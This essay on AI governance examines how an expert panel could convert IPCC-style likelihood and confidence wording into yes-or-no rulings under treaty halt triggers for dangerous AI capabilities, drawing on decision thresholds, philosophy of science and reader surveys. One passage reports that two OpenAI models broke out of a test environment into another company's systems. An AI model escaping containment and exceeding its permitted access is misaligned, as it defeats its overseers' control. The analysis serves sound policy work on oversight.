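# Turning calibrated confidence statements into yes-or-no rulings on AI capability thresholds

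## What a halt trigger asks of an expert panel

A halt trigger is a rule that the training of an AI model must stop once the model has an ability the rule describes, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or designing and training a better model without human help. People who write such rules call this ability a capability threshold. Whether a particular model has reached the threshold is a technical question, so a panel of experts is a natural choice to decide it.

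Scientific panels usually publish confidence statements, which are findings with a graded word for how probable they are, how well the evidence supports them, or both. Suppose a treaty requires its members to stop training any model that can design its own successor. The panel tests a new model and reports that it is "unlikely" to have this ability, with "medium confidence". "Unlikely" doesn't mean "no", and a one-in-four chance of something very dangerous might be reason enough to stop. It is also unclear how "medium confidence" should affect the decision. The treaty's members need a ruling, an official yes or no on whether training must stop, and the panel's report doesn't give them one.

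### The conditional halts proposed in 2026

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for pauses triggered by tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Such broad agreement is easier to get when "sufficiently" and "detected" let each respondent imagine a different threshold.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause AI development. Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development if* (2026) reports that this would apply if advanced systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. Anthropic said a pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it. It also wanted labs in several countries to agree to stop "under the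 same conditions", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not want one yet. They singled out the danger of AI that designs its successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They turned to the government partly because of competition between labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

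Two statements from September define the condition in terms of safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), state lawmakers asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework at once and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race. Someone would also have to rule on whether that condition had been met.

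An unconditional call for a slowdown needs no expert panel, because there is no threshold to rule on. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for an immediate slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But Anthropic's policy chief then asked for a national law with mandatory testing and a power to block models that prove unsafe, which would require a panel to decide whether a model has proved unsafe.

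None of these proposals included a number. "Faster than society can manage the risks" compares two speeds that nobody knows how to measure, so a panel would have to decide what the phrase meant before ruling on it. Better drafting could fix some of that, but the difficulty of turning "unlikely, medium confidence" into a yes-or-no ruling would remain even if the treaty described the ability perfectly.

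### Two ways to be wrong

The panel's sentence has two parts, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability, given the evidence, that the model has the ability. Panels often express it with likelihood terms, which are words that stand for ranges of probability. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, "unlikely" covers 0 to 33%. Confidence is a judgment of how good the evidence is and how much experts agree on it, and it is not a probability. For example, someone can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 5% estimate based on two hurried tests.

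A panel can make a false halt, ruling yes when the model lacks the ability, or a missed crossing, ruling no or never ruling when the model has it. On the same evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (Douglas, 2007) gives two examples of institutions that have chosen which error to accept more often. Emergency rooms admit many people who are not having heart attacks so that they miss very few who are. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict fewer innocent ones.

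How far to lean depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, F the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed crossing. Measure both costs against what the right ruling would have brought, so that a right ruling costs nothing. A panel that rules yes loses F if the ability is absent, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A panel that rules no has an expected loss of p × M. Yes is the better ruling when

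(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the probability at which the ruling becomes yes. It is a special case of a rule for choosing between any two acts, which Jeffrey (1956) states in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. The rule weights the difference the choice makes in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds up the results. Only the ratio of the differences matters, so one can say how many false halts would be as bad as one missed crossing without pricing a catastrophe in dollars.

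If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a false halt is nine times as bad as a missed crossing, it is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The table applies all three thresholds to a panel that puts the probability at 20%.

| Cost of false halt to cost of missed crossing | Decision threshold | Expected loss if yes | Expected loss if no | Better ruling |
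|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 7.2 | 0.2 | No |

So the same finding, from the same tests, can require a halt under one treaty and permit training under another.

"Unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 33%. If the probability threshold for a yes is 50% or 90%, that whole range falls below it and the ruling is no. If the threshold is 10%, the word covers both 3%, where the ruling should be no, and 30%, where it should be yes. The word therefore doesn't determine the ruling at the kind of low threshold that people who fear a missed crossing would choose.

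Expected loss is linear in p, so the formula uses only the panel's mean estimate of p and has no term for "medium confidence". A panel that gives equal weight to 2% and 28% should rule as if it were sure of 15%. Confidence does affect whether another month of testing would be worth the wait and whether the panel can defend any value of p.

Both harms also depend on how the treaty works. M, the harm that halting would have prevented, is smaller if less cautious developers carry on, because halting one lab then prevents less. Reuters reports Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could backfire in that situation. If M falls from 9 to 3 while F stays at 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. F depends on the rules for lifting a halt. A false halt that ends after a few weeks of retesting does less harm than one that lasts a year, which justifies a lower threshold. Negotiators should therefore settle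 enforcement before they set the threshold.

### Who chooses the costs

F and M are judgments about what matters and how much. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether scientists should make such judgments, and the answer directly affects what a treaty can require of its panel.

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one, so whoever accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner points out that anyone sensible demands more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists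 demanded, before the first atomic test, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they ever considered the question in that form. An AI panel would be in much the same position, except that a treaty could require it to address the question openly beforehand.

Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis depends on the consequences of error, scientists should not accept hypotheses, because the same hypothesis informs many decisions in which an error would have different consequences. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate children needs far more assurance than a vet about to inoculate pet monkeys, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits them both. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability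 and let each user decide.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and so must still judge whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey addressed this argument on the last page of his paper, although Douglas, who later made the same argument, wrote that to her knowledge Rudner's critics never had. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He also counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

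Douglas goes well beyond Rudner by showing how early the judgments start. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth group as a control, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined those slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. They had to make a judgment about each doubtful slide. Calling too few of them cancerous makes dioxin look safer than it is and weakens regulation, while calling too many does the reverse. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Testers of AI models face similar judgments, for instance when a model finishes nine steps of a ten-step attack and somebody has to score the attempt.

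Douglas doubts that scientists can avoid value judgments by estimating their uncertainty at each step and carrying it through to the end. Some error rates are unknown, such as how often death certificates misreport a rare cancer. Every estimate of uncertainty is also uncertain itself, so somebody must still judge whether it is good enough to use. That is a value judgment too, made at an earlier step where fewer people will notice it.

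The best answer to Douglas is *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013). Betz argues that the whole critique rests on the premise that scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses under uncertainty. Advisers can instead report a range, run several models side by side, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. They can keep weakening a finding until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic, which is fallible in principle but doesn't worry policymakers. Betz's model is the IPCC, which instructs its authors to claim less as their understanding gets poorer, down to reporting only that a process is poorly understood.

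Philosophers have contested this. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply, argues that IPCC authors still have to "translate" their claims for their audience and that the critique applies to that translation. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion by appealing to the form in which advisers must communicate their results. With a fixed vocabulary, for example, a panel torn between 25% and 40% has to choose whether to write "unlikely", and the choice can matter a good deal to readers.

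For a halt trigger, though, Betz's concession matters more. He writes that the critique would be "very strong and convincing" if scientists did have to give plain answers, and a panel that must issue a ruling does have to give one. Careful hedging makes for honest advice, but it can prevent such a panel from ruling at all, because the findings that survive enough hedging ("we have not been able to refute that the model has this ability") are true of a great many models and settle nothing about any of them.

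Jeffrey's position leaves some room for a panel to rule on a halt trigger. He objects to verdicts that serve many purposes, but this ruling serves only one, which is to decide whether training stops or continues. He explicitly allows scientists to make a separate decision for each use. If insurers or export officials start using the ruling for their own ends, his objection applies again, as it does when a doctor and a vet rely on the same verdict. But a decision for a particular use requires knowing how bad each possible error would be in that use, and reporting a probability and leaving acceptance to others works only if the others have said what they will do with that probability.

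When the treaty fixes the decision threshold, the panel can avoid judging which error is worse. If the panel reports a 20% probability that the capability threshold has been crossed and the treaty requires a halt at 10%, the ruling is yes, and no panel member has had to weigh a false halt against a missed crossing. In Betz's version, a conditional finding, such as "if a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, then training should stop", keeps the value judgment in the "if" clause, where the scientist doesn't have to endorse it.

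If nobody has set how probable a crossing must be for the panel to rule yes, the panel sets that probability itself by ruling. Suppose its members privately think there is a 20% chance that the capability threshold has been crossed, and they rule no. That is the better ruling only if F / (F + M) is at least 20%, where F is the harm from a false halt and M is the harm from a missed crossing. This means a missed crossing is at most four times as bad as a false halt. The members may believe that, but more likely nobody asked them, and the governments bound by the ruling never agreed to it either.

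Douglas's argument still partly applies when the threshold is fixed. Panel members who know that the line is at 10% also know the consequences of writing 12% rather than 8%, and with thin evidence either figure may be defensible. But they have much less discretion than they would with an open threshold. They can shade an estimate by a few points, but they can't choose whether the threshold is 10% or 90%, and other experts can check the estimate against the test results.

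### When the evidence settles nothing

Tests of a model can leave the panel in one of three positions. If the model demonstrated the ability while testers watched, the tests rule it in. If the model failed repeatedly under conditions in which a model with the ability would almost certainly have succeeded, the tests rule it out. Otherwise, the tests are inconclusive. For example, the model may have failed when testers had only a week, and better tools or another month of effort might have revealed the ability.

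If the tests rule the ability in, p is close to 1 and the ruling is yes for all but the most extreme thresholds. If they rule it out, p is close to 0 and the ruling is no. If they do neither, the panel may still be able to apply the formula by defending a number, or a range that lies wholly on one side of the threshold. A range of 3 to 30%, for example, doesn't settle whether p is above a threshold of 10%. Often the panel won't be able to defend either a number or a one-sided range. Jeffrey noted that the most influential school of statisticians in his day held that in many cases no numerical probability is justified. On that view, entering zero or 50% would be just as wrong as entering any other number.

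Training continues while the panel deliberates, so without a further rule an undecided panel has the same effect as a no. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches "critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy, work will stop until the safeguards have caught up. In the summer of 2026, two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the episode may have crossed that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI shut down and locked away the research prototype involved and, according to Axios, paused parts of its frontier development. But at the end of July there was still no public ruling on whether the critical threshold had been crossed.

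A treaty can close this gap with a default ruling for cases where the panel can rule the ability neither in nor out. One way to choose the default is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, discussed by Jeffrey, which selects the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of a yes is F and the worst outcome of a no is M, so the default is yes if a missed crossing is even slightly worse. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general policy. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said we lacked an account of when.

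The threshold formula supplies part of that account, because setting a default amounts to setting a decision threshold. Suppose "ruled out" means the panel puts the probability below 5%, and "ruled in" means above 95%. A default of yes then halts training whenever the panel cannot get below 5%, which is the right policy if a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false halt. A default of no lets training continue until the panel gets above 95%, which is the right policy if a false halt is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. The default also determines who has a reason to pay for better tests. If the default is yes, a developer who wants to keep training must produce evidence that the ability is absent, whereas if it is no, the developer does best when testing is not very thorough.

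## The IPCC's scales of likelihood and confidence

Betz's model of an honest adviser is the IPCC, and its vocabulary is the obvious one for an AI panel to borrow. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out that vocabulary. IPCC authors judge research that others have published and do no new research for their reports. The note gives them a common procedure for making these judgments.

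### How authors grade a finding

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then grades agreement across the field, not just among its own members, as low, medium or high. An AI panel would struggle to grade agreement this way, since its members may be the only outsiders who have examined an unreleased model.

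The team uses these two grades to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no fixed formula, so the same pair of grades can lead to different levels, as long as better evidence and more agreement generally go with higher confidence. The team explains its reasoning in the chapter, in what the note calls a traceable account. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

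If statistics, models or a poll of experts can support a probability, the team adds a likelihood term. The table lists the seven standard terms and three extra ones that authors may use. Its last two columns show the ruling that would follow from each term at two decision thresholds.

| Term | Probability | Ruling at a 10% threshold | Ruling at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yes | Yes |
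| Extremely likely (extra) | 95–100% | Yes | Yes |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Yes | Yes |
| Likely | 66–100% | Yes | Yes |
| More likely than not (extra) | Over 50% | Yes | Yes |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Yes | Unsettled |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unsettled | No |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | No | No |
| Extremely unlikely (extra) | 0–5% | No | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | No | No |

Authors don't have to assign a likelihood term. A team with limited evidence and low agreement reports only those two grades. If the variable is ambiguous or can't be measured well, the team should not assign a confidence level either. This will often be true of a new AI ability, so a panel could follow the note exactly and never publish anything that a treaty's parties could act on. The panel couldn't use "about as likely as not" instead, because under the note, authors may not use that term to express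 a lack of knowledge.

The current assessment cycle has not replaced this system. The Sixth Assessment Report took the same approach as the Fifth (Dethier 2023, *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*). Janzwood (2020) pointed out in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the framework had not been updated since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. The Seventh Assessment Report is now in draft, and the IPCC (2026) opened the first draft of its physical-science volume to expert review from 10 August to 2 October. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues 2026), prepared for a February workshop, still cited the 2010 note as the source of the IPCC's confidence statements.

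This may change. One aim of that workshop was to work out how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessments. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), by Miersch, Lamb, Mastrandrea and colleagues, recommends an updated framework for studies of climate policy, because confidence statements in those studies often rest on expert judgment rather than on a process that others could repeat.

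### Wide ranges and a fixed threshold

At a 10% threshold, "very unlikely" means no, but "unlikely" leaves the ruling open, as the previous section showed. At a 50% threshold, "unlikely" also means no, and "about as likely as not" leaves the ruling open.

The ranges also overlap, so a probability of 4% counts as "extremely unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Panel members who estimate 4%, 9% and 25% can therefore all sign "unlikely" without changing their estimates, and a panel under pressure to agree will drift towards the term with the widest range. The definitions don't imply that a panel that meant "very unlikely" would have written it, though a reader may assume so. Dethier, who has studied the language closely, finds it unclear whether high confidence in "likely" means high confidence in "likely but not virtually certain".

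Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow the categories to have "fuzzy" boundaries, so a team could defend calling 11% "very unlikely". That hardly matters in a climate report, but it matters a lot for a treaty with a threshold of exactly 10%, because the one term that looked decisive could describe a probability on either side of the threshold.

Numbers would solve most of this. Under the note, authors with enough information should already give a range such as 90–95% instead of a term. In a proposal for an IPCC meeting in Oslo (IPCC 2016), the psychologist David Budescu suggested pairing every word with a number and letting authors narrow the default range, as in "Likely (65%-75%)". A treaty could go further and require the panel to state whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Panel members with estimates of 4%, 9% and 25% would then have to address their disagreement.

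### Confidence is not a discount on likelihood

Suppose one panel reports with low confidence that a model is "likely" to have a dangerous ability, and another reports with high confidence that a second model is "about as likely as not" to have it. Nobody can say which model is closer to being halted. According to the note, confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", so low confidence can't be converted into a lower (or higher) likelihood.

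The note discourages such pairs. Authors who give a likelihood should normally have high or very high confidence in it, and readers should assume they do when no confidence level is stated. Authors still pair likelihoods with lower levels. The Fifth Assessment Report, for example, called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with medium confidence. The authors Janzwood interviewed disagreed about what the pairing meant. Some considered the two scales interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of the likelihood estimate.

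Dethier describes a case in which doubt about the methods changed the likelihood term instead of the confidence level. Two studies implied that greenhouse gases were "very likely" to have caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The IPCC wrote "likely", to allow for uncertainty that the studies had left out. Dethier suggests that authors should weaken the likelihood term if they are fairly sure that the missing uncertainty would weaken the finding, and lower the confidence level if they can't tell whether it would weaken or strengthen it. Practice varies between chapters.

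For a halt trigger, this choice of format can change the ruling. Suppose a panel's tests point to "very unlikely", but its members suspect that the testers missed something. If they write "very unlikely, medium confidence", the ruling under a 10% threshold is no. If they express the same doubt by writing "unlikely" instead, the threshold gives no answer and the default ruling applies.

A rule that uses only the panel's probability also ignores disagreement among its members. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), imagine a group of coin experts who all put the chance of heads at one half, and a second group in which half say zero and half say one. An observer asked for one number might say 50% in both cases, but with much less confidence in the second.

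### Letting the stakes decide how much confidence is enough

Bradley and colleagues want decisions to take confidence into account. The standard theory behind the threshold formula does not include it, and requires a single probability where IPCC authors give a range.

A defender of the standard theory would tell the policymaker to use a best guess. The philosopher John Broome says roughly this about climate policy: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". Bradley and colleagues answer that a policymaker may reasonably refuse to base a high-stakes decision on guesses that only fill gaps in the evidence. In a puzzle they borrow from Karl Popper, one coin has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and nobody knows anything about a second coin. It seems reasonable to prefer betting on the first, but the standard theory gives no reason to do so once someone has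 assigned both coins a 50% chance of heads.

Their alternative, which builds on earlier work by Hill, has three steps:

1. The experts sort the possible probability estimates by how plausible they are. The most plausible ones make up a narrow range, which deserves only modest confidence. Adding the less plausible ones widens the range and raises the confidence that it leaves out nothing reasonable.
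2. The decision-maker judges how much is at stake, and the stakes fix how much confidence the decision requires.
3. The decision must then respect every probability in the range that goes with that level of confidence.

So higher stakes demand higher confidence, and higher confidence means a wider range of probabilities, because it is easier to be sure of a vague claim than of a precise one. The Fifth Assessment Report, for example, estimated how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It called warming of more than 6°C "very unlikely" with medium confidence, and warming between 1.5°C and 4.5°C "likely" with high confidence. The second statement leaves a probability of at most about a third for everything outside those limits, so it follows with high confidence that warming above 6°C is "unlikely". The report can therefore support 0–10% with medium confidence and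 0–33% with high confidence, without contradiction.

Suppose the decision threshold is 20%, and an AI panel reports, with medium confidence, a 5–15% probability that a model can design its own successor. With high confidence, it can only give a range of 2–30%. If the treaty requires medium confidence, the ruling is no, because the whole range is below the threshold. If it requires high confidence, the range includes the threshold, and the ruling depends on which part of the range is used to decide.

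| Threshold | Confidence required | Range | Lower end governs | Midpoint governs | Upper end governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Medium | 5–15% | No | No | No |
| 20% | High | 2–30% | No | No | Yes |
| 10% | Medium | 5–15% | No | Tie | Yes |
| 10% | High | 2–30% | No | Yes | Yes |

Bradley and colleagues discuss several rules for choosing with a range. The best known is maximin expected utility, which judges each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. A halt looks worst at the lower end, where the model is probably harmless, and continuing looks worst at the upper end. Call the ends a and b, and let F and M be the costs of a false halt and a missed crossing. The worst expected loss is then (1 − a) × F for a yes and b × M for a no, so the rule picks yes when

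(1 − a) × F < b × M

Dividing both sides by F + M and writing t for the decision threshold F / (F + M) gives (1 − a) × t < b × (1 − t), or

t < b / (1 − a + b)

Under this rule, the range 5–15% has the same effect as a single probability of 0.15/1.10, or about 14%. The range 2–30% has the same effect as 0.30/1.28, or about 23%. With a threshold of 20% and the same test results, training continues if the treaty requires medium confidence and stops if it requires high confidence.

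Bradley and colleagues think maximin is arguably too cautious, since it ignores everything between the extremes. A less cautious rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Equal weights give the midpoint column in the table, and unequal weights move the result towards one extreme. Someone has to choose the weights based on their attitude to risk, which no test of the model can determine.

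The slogan "higher stakes demand higher confidence" doesn't by itself favour caution about AI. A developer can use it to argue that the panel should have high confidence that a model is dangerous before halting a hugely expensive training run. Someone worried about the model can use it to argue that the panel should have high confidence that the model is safe before letting it train. If the lower end of the probability range governs, moving from medium to high confidence lowers the governing probability from 5% to 2%, which makes a halt harder to obtain. If the upper end governs, the same move raises it from 15% to 30%, which makes a halt easier. A treaty that adopts the scheme without specifying which end governs leaves hard cases undecided.

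The scheme also requires a panel to give a range for each level of confidence that the treaty might require, which is more than IPCC authors usually provide. The treaty must specify which stakes require which level. Bradley and colleagues hold that value judgments should come from society or the policymaker rather than from scientific reports, and linking stakes to confidence looks like such a judgment.

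Whether the IPCC should adopt the underlying idea is still disputed. A published comment recommended against a related proposal from the same three philosophers for combining the two scales. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied that the comment misunderstood them. They attributed resistance to trading precision for confidence to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC, and added that IPCC authors had already used a version of the disputed procedure in the Sixth Assessment Report.

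### What a likelihood term measures

Dethier argues that likelihood terms in IPCC reports often don't give the probability that a finding is true, contrary to what all of the above assumes.

The trouble is that IPCC authors often combine Bayesian and classical statistics, which measure different things. Bayesian methods start from a prior probability, update it on the data, and end with a probability that the hypothesis is true. Classical methods measure how surprising the data would be if a hypothesis were true. To estimate how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019, IPCC authors used three studies, including a Bayesian one that gave 0.89–1.17°C and a classical one that gave 0.92–1.30°C. They took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, which was 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely".

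Dethier concludes that such a term expresses only a "thin" score of how compatible the evidence is with the hypothesis, according to the best method available. This lets the IPCC summarise a field whose members use different methods, but it also makes the score unsafe to put into a decision formula, which Dethier warns against doing "except with extreme care".

A panel assessing an AI model could easily confuse the probability of a test result with the probability that the model has the ability being tested. Suppose a model with the ability would fail a set of tests only 5% of the time, a model without it would always fail, and the model under review fails. The probability that this model has the ability depends on what the panel believed before the tests, so the panel can't simply report 5%. If it started at 50%, the probability is now 0.025/0.525, or just under 5%. If it started at 90%,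 perhaps because the model's predecessor came close, the probability is 0.045/0.145, or 31%. If the threshold for ruling yes is 10%, a panel that started at 50% should rule no, and one that started at 90% should rule yes.

A treaty can avoid the problem by requiring the panel to give its own probability, after considering all the evidence, that the model has the ability. Dethier mentions a similar option for the IPCC, but notes that it would raise a larger question about whether the organisation should interpret research or merely summarise it. That question is easier for a halt panel, which exists to interpret the evidence. The drawback is that the panel's starting point becomes visible and people will fight over it, though they probably should, since it can decide the ruling.

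### How people read the words

Readers can misunderstand a likelihood term even when the writer has chosen it correctly. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked American volunteers to read sentences from IPCC reports and assign numbers to the likelihood terms. The volunteers' answers differed from the official ranges even when they had the definitions in front of them.

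*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the exercise with 25 samples of lay readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. One sentence described more frequent heat waves and heavy rain as "very likely", which officially means at least 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers answered around 70%, and only a small minority gave a figure in the official range. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readers whose answers matched the official meaning.

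Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person. A halt treaty would not achieve much without both the US and China, so its threshold has to mean the same thing in English and Chinese, as "10%" does but "very unlikely" apparently does not.

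Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were writing for the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle. The survey went out in 2018, and 346 experts opened it, though many skipped questions. Each saw "likely" and "very unlikely", paired with high or medium confidence, both on their own and inside a sentence from an IPCC report. For each version, they gave the lower and upper ends of the probability range they thought best represented the finding.

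| Wording | Share of answers inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10%. When IPCC authors interpreted "very unlikely, medium confidence", about four in five of their answers extended beyond that range, and so above 10%. If a panel used that phrase under a treaty with a 10% threshold, most of these experts would have read it as allowing a yes ruling.

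Confidence also affected their answers, which the guidance note doesn't provide for. With medium instead of high confidence, both ends of the range moved towards 50%, and the ranges became about three percentage points wider on average. As Kause and colleagues point out, this is the opposite of Bradley and colleagues' scheme, in which a wider range deserves more confidence. The survey measured what a fixed phrase conveys, whereas the scheme describes how one body of evidence can support several ranges. Even so, experts asked to use the scheme would be working against their habits, so a treaty would have to give them training or spell out the procedure.

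The survey is limited because its respondents chose to take part and, when they saw a phrase in a real sentence, may have reported their view of the climate claim rather than the phrase's meaning. Also, 87% of the physical scientists said they knew the note well, compared with 64% of the social scientists and engineers. Still, the respondents were writing IPCC reports, and an AI panel's members would probably start with much less practice.

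### Whether assessments lean towards caution

A fixed threshold works only if the panel reports the probability it believes. Some researchers think scientific assessments systematically play down bad news. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists, and the IPCC's physical-science authors in particular, had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Their cases included Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggested that norms such as restraint and moderation lead scientists to distrust alarming results more than reassuring ones.

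The IPCC's choice of terms also seems cautious. In the physical-science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report, the average confidence level is medium and the average likelihood term is only "likely" or "unlikely", even though climate scientists strongly agree on the field's main conclusions.

The counts are weaker evidence than they look. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, without a qualifier, so the counts omit some of the most secure conclusions. Their note also discourages low-confidence findings outside areas of major concern, which reduces the number at the low end. Medium confidence may be the right level for many open questions. Usage has also changed over time, as Kause and colleagues cite two studies showing that authors have used high confidence levels more often since the first report in 1990.

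Showing a lean would require comparing the terms with what happened later. "Likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, so if 95% of the findings that authors called "likely" turned out to be true, they would have been right by their own definition, even if the term might look like an understatement. Brysse and colleagues do compare predictions with outcomes, so their evidence is better than a count. But they examined selected cases, and they acknowledge that scientists sometimes over-predicted, though less often. A lean towards less alarming predictions seems plausible for some parts of climate science, but nobody has shown that it carries over to AI panels, whose members may have quite different incentives.

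If a panel did lean that way, its treaty would in practice have a different threshold from the one its members signed. Suppose the panel reports half the probability that the evidence supports. A treaty threshold of 10% then triggers a halt only when the evidence supports a probability above 20%. That would be the right threshold if a missed crossing were four times as bad as a false halt, but the negotiators had settled on nine times.

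Cautious wording can also have the opposite effect. If a panel believes the probability is 4% but writes "unlikely" to be on the safe side, a clear no becomes an unsettled case. If the default ruling is yes, a model that should have continued is halted.

Negotiators who expect the panel to understate probabilities could cut the threshold from 10% to 5%. This works if the panel halves its figures, but if it reports them accurately, training stops at a true 5%, half the level the negotiators wanted. It would be better to measure the panel's bias. The panel could estimate probabilities for smaller questions that will soon be answered, such as whether a model will pass a given test after another month of work, and the treaty's members could check whether outcomes it rates at 10% happen about one time in ten.

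## How the International AI Safety Report states uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report is AI's counterpart to the IPCC's assessments. Thirty nations agreed to create it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025.

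More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. The EU, the UN, the OECD and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, each nominated an adviser. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. The report "does not make specific policy recommendations", so a halt panel would have to derive its ruling from the report's findings.

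### "Likely" without a range

The International AI Safety Report does not define any likelihood terms or confidence levels in its introduction or glossary. The glossary explains "probabilistic" and "risk threshold" but not "likely", which the report uses when it predicts that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, but here it could mean 55% or 95%.

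"Plausible" is even less precise. The International AI Safety Report says it is plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That may stop governments from planning for only one future, but it doesn't help a panel that needs to know whether a particular outcome is more than 10% likely.

The International AI Safety Report describes thin evidence in phrases such as "early-stage and mixed" instead of grading it, and lists what is missing under the heading "Evidence gaps". Without a common scale like the IPCC's, readers can't easily compare one finding with another.

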